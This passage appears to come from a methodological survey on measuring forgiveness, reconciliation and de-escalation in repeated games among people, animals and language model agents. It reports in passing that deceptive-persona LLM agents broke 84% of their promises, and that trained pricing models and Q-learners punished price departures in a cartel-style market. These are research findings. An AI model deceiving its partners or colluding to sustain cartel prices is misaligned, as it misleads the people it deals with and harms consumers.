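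The method can only identify strategies on its list. Because games averaged about eight rounds, the list left out fixed-length punishments longer than two rounds, so the method may classify some people who punished for three or four rounds as playing grim trigger. It would classify generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random, as a strategy that waits for three defections before punishing. When Fudenberg and colleagues allowed for random strategies, most of the leniency still seemed to come from players who looked back more than one round.

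The results below come from each person's last four partners.

| Ratio of benefit to cost | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness | Share using lenient strategies | Share using forgiving strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 29% | 15% | 18% | 31% |
| 2 | 49% | 63% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 67% | 33% | 60% | 44% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 63% | 57% |

(For leniency at 1.5, the paper's text has 17%, but its table and the follow-up study both have 29%.)

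Leniency rose sharply between ratios of 1.5 and 2, while forgiveness rose only between 2 and 2.5. At a ratio of 2, an estimated 46% of players used lenient but unforgiving strategies, grim triggers that waited for two or three rounds with a defection before defecting permanently.

Noise made people more lenient and more forgiving. At the ratio of 4, leniency rose from 42% without errors to 77% with an error rate of 1/16, and forgiveness rose from 19% to 47%. Many players said they had attributed the first defection to an error. Both figures were lower at an error rate of 1/8 than at 1/16, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

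To compare earnings, they simulated each strategy against the estimated mix of strategies in its treatment. The table gives expected points per partner.

| Strategy | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
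| Two tits for two tats | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |
| Lenient grim, waits for two | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 0.90 | 8.44 | 14.53 | 29.56 |
| Lenient grim, waits for three | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |

Constant defection did best at the ratio of 1.5. At each higher ratio, the best strategy that people used was lenient but not always forgiving, since at a ratio of 2 it was a grim trigger.

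The value of forgiveness also depends on how patient the strategy is. At the ratio of 4, tit-for-tat earns 5.0 points more than grim trigger, but the advantage of the forgiving strategy shrinks to 1.8 points when both wait for two bad rounds and 0.3 when both wait for three. A patient strategy seldom starts punishing, so it matters less whether it can stop. At the ratio of 2, the unforgiving version earns slightly more in both of the patient pairs. (The pairs aren't perfectly matched, because the grim triggers also react to their own defections.)

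Generosity doesn't seem to explain the leniency. After the game, participants could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to let a defection pass.

### When players can see what the other meant

If people are lenient because a defection might be an accident, showing them the partner's intention should change their behaviour. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) repeated the game at ratios of 1.5 and 4 with the same error rate of 1/8, but told players what the partner had chosen and what the computer had carried out. They compared the results with earlier sessions in which intentions were hidden, and with games without errors.

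| | 1.5, hidden | 1.5, visible | 1.5, no errors | 4, hidden | 4, visible | 4, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 32% | 60% | 49% | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Leniency | 29% | 28% | 15% | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Forgiveness | 13% | 6% | 5% | 30% | 17% | 19% |

Visible intentions raised cooperation to about the level of the error-free games, but forgiveness fell at both ratios and leniency fell at the ratio of 4. This was partly because, when intentions were visible, Rand and colleagues calculated leniency and forgiveness from what players meant to do, so overlooking an accident no longer counted as leniency.

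Accidents can make up a large share of visible defections. Suppose a partner means to defect in 10% of rounds and errors reverse 1/8 of intended moves. Accidental defections then occur in 0.9 × 1/8, or 11%, of rounds and deliberate ones in 0.1 × 7/8, or 9%, so more than half of the defections a player sees are accidents. Equally tolerant people could show 66% leniency towards this mixture and 55% towards deliberate defections.

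When the partner's intention and the executed move differed, 82% of players' next moves followed the intention. The rest of the evidence on accidents is more tentative. At the ratio of 1.5, about 15% of players (standard error 6 percentage points) used a strategy that treated accidental defections as if they were deliberate. At 4, about 19% (standard error 10 percentage points) used a version of tit-for-tat that retaliated only if the partner had both meant to defect and done so. It did not punish a partner whose intended defection the computer had changed to cooperation.

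### Twenty-five language models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* applies the broadest definition of forgiveness to 25 models from seven developers. The models made 826,990 decisions across 38 games. The cooperation figures pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The table shows ten of the models.

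| Model | Cooperation overall | After cooperation | After defection | Replies to defection | Type in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 179 | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 227 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 1,875 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 181 | Grudge-holder |
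| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 195 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 1,726 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 248 | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 2,370 | Strict reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 1,957 | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2,359 | Unconditional defector |

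A strict reciprocator cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% of the time after defection. A grudge-holder also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% of the time after defection. By these thresholds, GPT-4.1 should be a grudge-holder. Tit-for-tat should be one too, because it never cooperates straight after a defection, yet the study describes the strict reciprocators as close to tit-for-tat.

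A grudge is distinguished by how an agent treats an opponent that has gone back to cooperating. The "after cooperation" column includes those moves but mixes them with moves towards opponents that never defected. The study also reports a retaliation rate, but this is the chance of defecting after a defection, so it is always 100% minus the forgiveness rate and adds no information. Opus 4.6, for example, has a forgiveness rate of 4.5% and a retaliation rate of 95.5%.

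A forgiveness rate pooled across opponents depends heavily on which opponents supplied the defections. One opponent was a script that always defects, and refusing to cooperate with it is self-protection rather than a sign of a grudge. In a ten-round game against this script, tit-for-two-tats would cooperate after only one of the nine defections it could respond to, a forgiveness rate of 11%, but it would score 100% against an opponent that defects only once. A high rate does not necessarily indicate tolerance. Llama has the third-highest rate of the 25, but it cooperates less often after the opponent cooperates than after the opponent defects.

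The samples are too small to support the distinction between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 4.5% represents about eight cooperative moves out of 179, and the 2.8% about five out of 181. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% level, an experimenter would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.045(1-0.045)+0.028(1-0.028)\right]}{(0.045-0.028)^2} \approx 1{,}900$$

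independent replies from each model. These models played each combination of game and opponent only once, and up to nine replies came from the same game, so 179 replies carry less information than 179 independent ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 have far more data, and their difference, 0.3% against 5.1%, is much too large to be chance. Its meaning is still uncertain, since both rates pool all types of opponent.

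The last round complicates the comparison further. The prompts told the models how many rounds there would be, so in round 10 of a ten-round game, cooperating could not earn a player any later cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed level, at 55.6% and 56.9%, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 58.9% in both rounds. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. The study suggests that cooperation is an end in itself for the Claude models, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned backward from the last round. Not every Claude model stayed level, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 60.9% to 32.2%.

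One in nine replies comes in the last round, when Gemini 3 Pro never cooperates. If its opponents' defections were spread evenly over the game, leaving out that round would raise its forgiveness rate from 2.8% to about 3.1%, and it would no longer count as a grudge-holder.

Round 2 is more useful for measuring leniency. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round, so any defection by an opponent in that round was unprovoked. The model's cooperation fell to 70.8% in round 2, which suggests that it retaliated immediately in many games. Splitting the round 2 figure by the opponent's first move would give a proper leniency rate, and the study's public data would allow this.

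Cooperation also changed between model generations. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). The 33-fold fall the study reports for OpenAI, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, compares models of different sizes. Among the Mini models alone, the rate fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%. The larger models show no steady decline, with 53.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4.

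Among Anthropic's models, the two Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger models about 70%. The study attributes the gap to capability, but the larger models played only against scripts, while the Haiku models also played against other language models. Haiku 4.5 was responding to a defection in 50% of its replies, compared with 28% for Opus 4.6.

If Haiku had kept its own two conditional rates but faced the opponents' moves that Opus faced, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first, up from 37%. Opus cooperated in 68%. The difference in opponents' moves may therefore account for nearly half of the gap between the two models, although Haiku caused some of that difference itself, because a model that defects more provokes more defections.

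Developers have since replaced the tested models with newer ones. The scores changed so much from one generation to the next that they are a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

### Messages and the return from mutual defection

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether messages help agents restore cooperation. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B played a noisy prisoner's dilemma, with or without the chance to send each other one sentence per round. Each agent had a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona, and each pairing of personas played 15 games in each condition. For neutral agents, the probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14) without messages to 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) with them.

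In one game without messages, two neutral agents retaliated out of step until both gave up and defected from about round 20 to the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, and one wrote "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". Both cooperated again in round 18.

Timing matters because an agent that returns to cooperation alone earns nothing in that round, while its partner earns 5. If two agents each return with probability 0.09 and decide independently, both return in the same round less than 1% of the time. If each returns with probability 0.22, both do so about 5% of the time. Messages that coordinate the return could raise this percentage much further without changing how often each agent returns, so a forgiveness rate for single agents may understate the messages' effect.

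How much of the increase is deliberate depends on whether the rate counts intended or executed moves. With 10% of moves reversed, an agent that always chose to defect after mutual defection would still appear to cooperate 10% of the time. An executed rate of 0.09 could therefore occur without any deliberate attempt to return to cooperation, whereas an intended rate of 0.09 would mean that the agent tried to cooperate in about one in eleven of those rounds.

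Pairs that get stuck in mutual defection also have a large influence on the result. Two agents that defect together for ten rounds contribute ten failures each, while two that recover at once contribute one success each. If messages prevent a few long deadlocks, the average can rise sharply even if most pairs behave as before. Counting each spell of mutual defection once, by whether the agents left it within a set number of rounds, would weight all spells equally.

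Messages did not make every persona more forgiving. Deceptive agents defected almost constantly with or without messages, and they broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. A neutral agent that refused to resume cooperating with such a partner would get a lower forgiveness score, just as an agent does when it refuses to cooperate with a script that always defects.

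## How long reconciliation takes

A feud ends when the opponents stop harming each other, but reconciliation also requires friendly contact. The stopping hazard measures how soon the harm stops, whether or not friendly contact follows.

In the twelve-turn record, harm first stops on turn 8, then stops on turn 10 for the rest of the record. Neither agent could have reconciled, because the kindest move in the game is to assign zero points. To observe reconciliation, an experimenter has to add a friendly act, such as a gift that takes 1 unit from the giver and brings the other agent 3, the mirror image of a punishment point. The act could also be a joint project that yields a return only if both agents contribute, so that one agent can't complete the reconciliation alone.

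In some games, harmful and friendly acts already fall on one scale. In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm hurts its rival by producing more than the cooperative quantity and helps it by producing less. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents play this game and built equations from the agents' moves and written reasoning. In those equations, an agent punishes its rival more when the rival produces above the cooperative quantity and less when it produces below it. An experimenter could therefore time how long an agent takes to return to that quantity, which would count as a ceasefire, and how long it takes to go below it, which would count as a friendly act.

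The measured reconciliation time depends on the starting turn and on how many quiet turns count as a ceasefire. The times below are for the twelve-turn record, with the ceasefire dated to the first turn of the quiet run.

| Clock starts at | One quiet turn | Two in a row | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forced provocation (turn 1) | 7 turns | 9 turns | 9 or more |
| A's first retaliation (turn 2) | 6 turns | 8 turns | 8 or more |
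| The last 6-point attack (turn 5) | 3 turns | 5 turns | 5 or more |

The last column gives lower limits because the record ends after three quiet turns.

Suppose the game had allowed gifts and A had given one on turn 12, which would be 11 turns after the provocation but only 3 after the last attack. Counting from the last attack isolates the time it takes to make peace once the fighting is over, but ignores how long the fighting lasted. Opponents who feud for 50 turns and then exchange gifts would look as quick to reconcile as opponents who feud for three.

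The measured length of reconciliation depends just as much on which event marks its end. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) simulates agents that remember a fixed number of past periods, with one defection in period 10. With a memory of one period, the negative response stops within two periods, but cooperation doesn't return to about its old level until period 15. With memories of five and ten periods, full recovery takes until periods 20 and 29, respectively.

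### A matched period without a conflict

Friendly contact after a fight is weak evidence of reconciliation if the two opponents would have met on friendly terms anyway. Researchers who study animal behaviour account for this by comparing how an animal behaves just after a conflict with how it behaves at a similar time on another day without one. Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and Cafazzo (2017), in *Post-conflict opponent affiliation reduces victim re-aggression in a family group*, used this method with a pack of 19 arctic wolves at a Czech zoo. They filmed the victim for ten minutes after an attack and again for ten minutes at the same time on the next possible day, provided that the victim had not been in a conflict in the preceding ten minutes.

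Each conflict and its control form a pair, which falls into one of three types.

| Type of pair | First friendly contact between the opponents |
|---|---|
| Attracted | Earlier after the conflict than in the control, or only after the conflict |
| Dispersed | Earlier in the control, or only in the control |
| Neutral | In the same minute of both periods, or in neither |

The conciliatory tendency subtracts the dispersed pairs, which show how often friendly contact comes first in the control:

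$$\text{conciliatory tendency} = \frac{\text{attracted} - \text{dispersed}}{\text{attracted} + \text{dispersed} + \text{neutral}}$$

The wolves had 52 attracted, 5 dispersed and 69 neutral pairs, which gives a pooled tendency of (52 − 5)/126, or 37%. Lazzaroni and colleagues report 46.87% because they averaged the tendencies of 13 individual wolves, leaving out those that had been victims in fewer than three conflicts. Most of the gap comes from one female, Musocorto, who was the victim in 35 of the 126 pairs and had a tendency of only 20%. She accounts for 28% of the pooled pairs but only 1/13, or 8%, of the average. Without her, the pooled tendency would be 40/91, or 44%. Three wolves with only three pairs each had tendencies of 67%, and one different outcome would have changed any of these by at least 33 percentage points.

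The pooled figure describes a typical conflict, while the average over individuals describes a typical wolf. The average is better for comparing groups in which a few animals fight much more than the rest, but it gives too much weight to animals with few recorded conflicts.

The average conciliatory tendency across individuals is lower in other species. Fraser and Bugnyar (2011), in *Ravens Reconcile after Aggressive Conflicts with Valuable Partners*, found 16% in 197 pairs from six captive ravens. Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, found 22% in 346 pairs at a Congolese sanctuary, with 27.1% of pairs attracted and 4.8% dispersed. A separate study, *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin*, also found 22%.

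A tendency near zero can mean that the animals ignore each other after a fight, or that some seek contact while others avoid it. A negative tendency suggests avoidance. In *The effect of domestication on post-conflict management*, Cafazzo, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2018) compared four wolf packs with four dog packs living under the same conditions and found that the wolves reconciled while the dogs avoided each other. The dog result is based on only 26 conflicts, compared with 175 for the wolves.

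The tendency also doesn't measure how much earlier the contact came, so a lead of one minute counts as much as a lead of nine. Cafazzo and colleagues therefore added the "time rule", which identifies the minutes in which first contacts are more common after conflicts than in controls. Among the arctic wolves, the excess was clear in the first minute, uncertain in the second and absent in the third, so a friendly contact eight minutes after a fight may be ordinary wolf behaviour.

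Two animals that have just fought are close together, so they are likely to meet again soon. A matched control can therefore mislead if it starts with them farther apart than they were after the fight. Puga-Gonzalez, Hildenbrandt and Hemelrijk (2009), in *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model*, simulated 12 macaques that had no rule for reconciling and no memory of whom they had fought. Their conciliatory tendency was still 7–17% when aggression was fierce and 16–22% when it was mild. When the simulation chose partners regardless of distance, these figures fell to 0–2% and 0–5%. The researchers had tuned the fierce version to match real macaques, so the size of its score is unsurprising, but the fall shows that nearness alone can look like reconciliation. Clay and de Waal guarded against this by starting a control only when the former opponents were within 10 metres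 of each other.

Pedruzzi, Galotti and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Value, Emotion, and Uncertainty Shape Conflict−Resolution Communication in a Wild Primate*, set the limit at 5 metres for geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands. They watched for up to three minutes and counted calls and facial signals as well as touch. Former opponents made friendly contact after 151 of 305 conflicts, but in only 19 of 305 controls. The pooled conciliatory tendency was therefore between 37% and 50%, depending on which contact came sooner when both a conflict and its matched control had one. The aggressor started the contact in 121 of the 151 cases. The recipient responded in kind in only 64 of the 151, so requiring a friendly reply would have cut the number of reconciled conflicts by more than half.

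### The same game, run twice

An experimenter studying artificial agents can save a game, make two copies and force a provocation in one of them. Both copies start from the same history, with the same partners, so the experimenter doesn't need to wait a day for a similar moment.

In the invented example below, ten saved games each continue for ten rounds in both versions, and agents may give each other gifts. Each number is the round in which an agent first gives a gift.

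| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With provocation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | none | none | none |
| Without | 5 | none | 7 | 2 | none | 9 | 3 | 6 | none | none |
| Type | attracted | attracted | attracted | neutral | attracted | attracted | dispersed | dispersed | neutral | neutral |

Five pairs are attracted, two dispersed and three neutral, so the conciliatory tendency is (5 − 2)/10, or 30%. Ten pairs are far too few to rely on. If provocation had no effect, each of the seven non-neutral pairs would be equally likely to be attracted or dispersed, and at least five would be attracted 23% of the time.

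The measure suits agents that seldom give gifts without a provocation. If two agents normally exchange gifts every round, the control has a gift in round 1, and the provoked copy can't have an earlier one. Every pair in which the provocation delays the first gift counts as dispersed, whether the agents resume giving in round 2 or never do. For agents that give this often, it is better to measure recovery time, the number of rounds until behaviour in the provoked copy matches the control again.

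### Counting the pairs that never reconcile

Seven of the ten provoked games had a gift, and the first one came after an average of three rounds. That average leaves out the other three games, in which the waiting time is censored at ten rounds. A survival curve includes them by showing the percentage of games still without a gift after each round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
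|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With provocation | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Without | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Half the provoked games have had a gift by round 3, but it takes until round 7 for half the controls to have one. By round 10 the gap has narrowed, with 30% of provoked games and 40% of controls still without a gift. The provocation mostly made gifts come earlier and added few extra ones, which a conciliatory tendency of 30% doesn't show.

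When some games stop early, the Kaplan–Meier method calculates the curve one round at a time:

$$S(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of games still running without a gift at the start of round $i$, and $d_i$ is the number that get their first gift in that round. Suppose game 10 crashes after round 3, when the curve is at 0.5, leaving four games still running without a gift. One of them gets its first gift in round 4, so the curve falls to 0.5 × 3/4, or 0.375. Another gets its first gift in round 8, so the curve falls to 0.375 × 2/3, or 0.25. The crashed game counts for the rounds it ran. The method works only if games stop for reasons unrelated to the chance of peace, which would not be true if they stopped because the agents had spent all their money on fighting.

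Averaging only the games in which an agent reconciles makes unforgiving agents look quicker to reconcile than they are. Suppose one agent reconciles in all ten of its games, five times in round 2 and five times in round 6, for an average of 4 rounds. Another reconciles in round 2 in two games and never in the other eight, for an average of 2, so it seems twice as quick. If every game without reconciliation counts as 10 rounds, the averages become 4 and 8.4. Reports should label these as averages over the first ten rounds only.

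In the simulations in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), a partner betrays an agent for 40 rounds and then behaves well for 80. The agent took an average of 3.5 rounds to choose that partner again under the fastest of six profiles and 14.5 under the slowest. These averages leave out the runs in which it never did, which were up to four of the 20 runs per profile. If the fastest profile had four such runs, counting each as 80 rounds would raise its average to (16 × 3.5 + 4 × 80)/20, or 18.8, which could make it slower than the profile reported as slowest.

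*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) reports the number of recoveries beside the average recovery time. In its 25-turn scripted dialogues, two versions of a language model agent with a simulated mood recovered in all five trials, at about turn 14. Two other versions never recovered, and the study gives their recovery time as infinite, although the trials can only show that it exceeds 25 turns. The script becomes conciliatory at turn 14, so the first two versions recovered almost immediately after the change, and their recovery time mainly reflects how long the script stayed hostile.

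*SODE* handles a similar gap when timing an agent's first defection. If the agent never defects, *SODE* records the number of rounds plus one. This correctly ranks such games last, but it makes averages depend on game length. An event that never happens would count as 11 in a ten-round game and 101 in a hundred-round game.

### Relapse

Opponents who have reconciled may fight again. In a study of wolves, Lazzaroni and colleagues found that the aggressor attacked again after friendly contact in 6 of 56 observation periods (11%), compared with 12 of 77 periods without friendly contact (16%), a reduction of about a third. They describe renewed aggression as half as frequent after friendly contact, which fits the raw counts but doesn't account for the different group sizes. They also found a reduction using a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual wolves and between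 pairs of opponents (p = 0.03).

Comparing whole observation periods in this way can exaggerate the benefit of reconciliation. An attack counts as a relapse only if it follows friendly contact, so attacks in the first moments after a conflict, when tempers may be worst, can't count against reconciliation. A fairer comparison divides attacks by the time at risk, counting each pair's minutes before friendly contact towards one rate and its minutes afterwards towards another.

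Fraser and Bugnyar also found that ravens were less likely to fight again after reconciling. They acknowledge that hostility may already have faded before the ravens made friendly contact, in which case the contact didn't cause the peace but reflected it. With artificial agents, an experimenter could test whether friendly contact has an effect by forcing a gift in one copy of a game and not in another.

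Time to relapse can also be censored by the end of a game. Suppose that in the invented example, the agents in games 1 and 3 attack again three rounds after their first gift. That is a relapse in two of the seven reconciled games, or 29%. But game 7 had its first gift in round 8 and ended two rounds later, so we can't know whether its agents would have relapsed in the third round. Of the six games that lasted long enough, two relapsed, or 33%. If a study counts a reconciliation only after, say, five peaceful rounds, it will misclassify late reconciliations as failures unless its games are long enough to include those rounds.

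### Matched controls for language models

No study of language models appears to have timed reconciliation against an undisturbed copy of the same game. The closest is Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which used such copies to measure retaliation between two price-setting firms. Tran and Yu copied a running market, including both agents' histories, their notes and the random numbers still to come. In one copy they forced a firm to cut its price by 10% for one period, then let both copies continue. For example, if both firms charge 1.81, the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the next period, but stays at 1.81 in the undisturbed copy, its response is 1 per unit of the cut. A firm that only maximized its current profit would also follow the cut, by about 0.3 to 0.4 per unit, so only a response above that level is evidence of punishment.

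Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that often undercut it, and then paired it with a copy of itself. In the run they describe most fully, it fully matched a forced one-period price cut. Eight periods later, its price was still lower than its twin's by 0.77 per unit of the cut. Recovery therefore took more than eight periods, but the comparison ended too early to show how many more. When they trained the same model against tit-for-tat instead, it ignored the cut, so there was no recovery to measure. GPT-5.2, which they prompted but did not train, matched the cut by 1.01 per unit.

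Tran and Yu found that simple learning programs called Q-learners also retaliated against a forced price rise, even though a price rise helps the other firm. They cut their own price by 1.26 for each unit of the rise. They had learned to punish any departure from the usual price. An experimenter who uses a price rise as the friendly act in this game can therefore provoke retaliation.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) follows pricing algorithms as they recover fully from a price cut and compares their profits with those in a run without the cut. The algorithms punish for one period and then return gradually to high prices. They match each other's price, both move slightly higher, and repeat until they reach the old level. Prices recover only if both firms match each rise, so one firm's recovery time depends on the other.

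With language models, two undisturbed copies may not behave alike. When Tran and Yu ran copies without any forced cut, the rival made identical moves in 94–98% of calls to models on their own servers but in only 23–45% of calls through OpenAI's interface. These differences create attracted and dispersed pairs by chance. The two types should balance over many games, but researchers running a small experiment could easily mistake the noise for reconciliation or avoidance.

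*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replays social deduction games between language models from saved points and measures this noise by running each control twice. The same approach would work here. Treating one control as if it contained a provocation and comparing it with the other should give a conciliatory tendency near zero. The spread around zero shows how large a result chance can produce.

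A forced provocation also adds text to what the model reads, and a model might react to any unusual event. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) discusses, among other controls, a placebo history with the same length and number of turns but harmless content. For a provocation, the control copy could report, in the same number of words, that the other agent made a neutral move.

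## Unilateral de-escalation

Before two opponents can reconcile, one of them usually has to ease off while the other is still attacking. A reduction in harm is unilateral if the other's last move did not invite it. When agents take turns, such a move has to meet two conditions:

$$h_t < r_{t-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_t < h_{t-2}$$

An agent de-escalates unilaterally when it does less harm than it has just received and less than it did on its own last turn. The first condition excludes an agent that only matches the other's reduction. The second excludes an agent that does 2 points of harm every turn, because it has not reduced anything even when its opponent does 5.

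In the twelve-turn record, A de-escalated unilaterally on turns 6 and 8. On turn 6 it did 3 points of harm after each agent had done 6 on its previous turn, and on turn 8 it did none after each had done 3. B's cut from 6 points to 3 on turn 7 doesn't qualify, because it only matched the cut A had just made. A also did no harm on turn 10, after receiving 2 points, but this doesn't qualify because A had already cut its harm to zero on turn 8.

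Three rates describe what happens around these moves.

| Rate | Cases | Counts as a success if | In the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Turns on which the agent has just been harmed and did harm on its own last turn | The agent makes a unilateral cut | A 2 of 3, B 0 of 3 |
| Answer | Unilateral cuts by the other agent | The agent's next act is no more harmful than the cut | B 1 of 2 |
| Persistence | The agent's own cuts that went unanswered | Its next act is no more harmful than its cut | A 1 of 1 |

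The answer rate depends on how strictly the rule defines an answer. After A's cut to zero, B went from 3 points to 2, so a rule that accepted any reduction would give B two answers out of two. Persistence can be measured only if some cuts go unanswered, so an agent whose partner answers every cut has no persistence rate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can meet both conditions only by cooperating after mutual defection. Its initiation rate is therefore $p_{DD}$, which Rapoport and Chammah called trust.

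### Cuts with other causes

An agent that doesn't want peace can still make a cut that meets both conditions, for example because it has run out of money. By the end of turn 7, A had paid 12 units for its own attacks and lost 45 to B's. If A had started with 57 units and could not go into debt, it would have had nothing left to spend, and bankruptcy would explain both its second cut and its persistence. As with the stopping hazard, the remedy is to count only cuts by agents that could have afforded to match the last attack.

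An agent with plenty of money may still punish less to save the fee. Punishing earns nothing, so an agent that cares only about its own total will stop once it sees no benefit in continuing. If agents reduce punishment just as often when it is free, they can't be doing it to save the fee.

A cut may also be a pause before a larger attack. Many of the quiet moves in Sugden and Wang's ticket game were only pauses. The persistence rate detects an agent that attacks again when its cut goes unanswered, but not one that waits for its opponent to relax before attacking. The experimenter therefore also has to check what the agent does over several turns after its cuts are answered. Agent A passes this test because it went down to zero after B matched its first cut.

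When agents know which round is last, punishment in that round cannot deter anything, so an agent that had been punishing to deter will stop. A few people in the experiment by Fehl and colleagues did the opposite and saved their revenge for the last round. If cuts in punishment are just as common when agents cannot tell which round is last, the approaching end did not cause them.

Random play also produces many cuts. If two agents choose every number from 0 to 10 with equal probability, a unilateral cut occurs on 35% of the turns where one is possible. At that rate, an agent with three such turns makes at least two cuts about 28% of the time, so A's initiation rate is no evidence of intent. Persistence is less likely to occur by chance, since a random player that has cut to zero chooses zero again on its next turn only one time in 11.

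### Osgood's proposal

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race through unilateral cuts. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side declares that it wants to reduce tension, then makes a series of small concessions, announcing each one beforehand. It continues for a while even if the other side does not respond, and makes larger concessions if the other side does. It also keeps the means to retaliate and uses them, in a limited way, if the other side takes advantage. In terms of the three rates, the side using GRIT initiates and persists in the hope of raising the other side's answer rate.

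Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested the idea by having 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four programs. The GRIT program made a general statement of intent, announced its choices and retaliated against some exploitation. The second program made deceptive announcements, the third played tit-for-tat without messages, and the fourth cooperated half the time. Both groups and individuals cooperated most with GRIT. In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it, and the difference had disappeared by the end.

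Tit-for-tat is a useful comparison because it returns concessions but never makes the first one after mutual defection. A program that always cooperates is also useful because it keeps making concessions and never retaliates. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) used both in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*. They classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors and had them play ten rounds against a program that cooperated half the time. For the next ten rounds, the program switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation. Both kinds of people responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Constant cooperation without announcements or retaliation was therefore not enough, though the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

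These experiments also leave open whether people responded to the concessions or to the words, because only the GRIT program made honest announcements. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, varied the two separately. Eighty people played a version of the game described as an arms race, with six levels of cooperation, against GRIT or tit-for-tat, each with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most, so words and concessions together worked better than either alone. GRIT's overall advantage may come mostly from the version with messages, so it is weaker evidence that concessions work without them.

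Stone's *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race* (1996) also used six levels and found that cooperators and competitors responded equally cooperatively to GRIT. But all 40 players faced GRIT, so the experiment can't show that it worked better than other strategies, and the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two types of player.

A program made the concessions in all four experiments, so the results measure how people respond to a unilateral cut but not how often people would make one.

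### Escalation in conversation

In a negotiation, agents can escalate with words, and a researcher has to classify what they say before calculating any rate. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, studied a role-played dispute between the buyer and the seller of a basketball jersey. They compared 248 dialogues between people with 1,000 between language models, 500 of them by GPT-4o mini and 250 each by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Threats, accusations and appeals to rules or fairness counted as competitive, and everything else as non-competitive. The two measures are

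$$\text{escalation} = \frac{\text{competitive replies to non-competitive turns}}{\text{non-competitive turns by the partner}}$$

$$\text{de-escalation} = \frac{\text{non-competitive replies to competitive turns}}{\text{competitive turns by the partner}}$$

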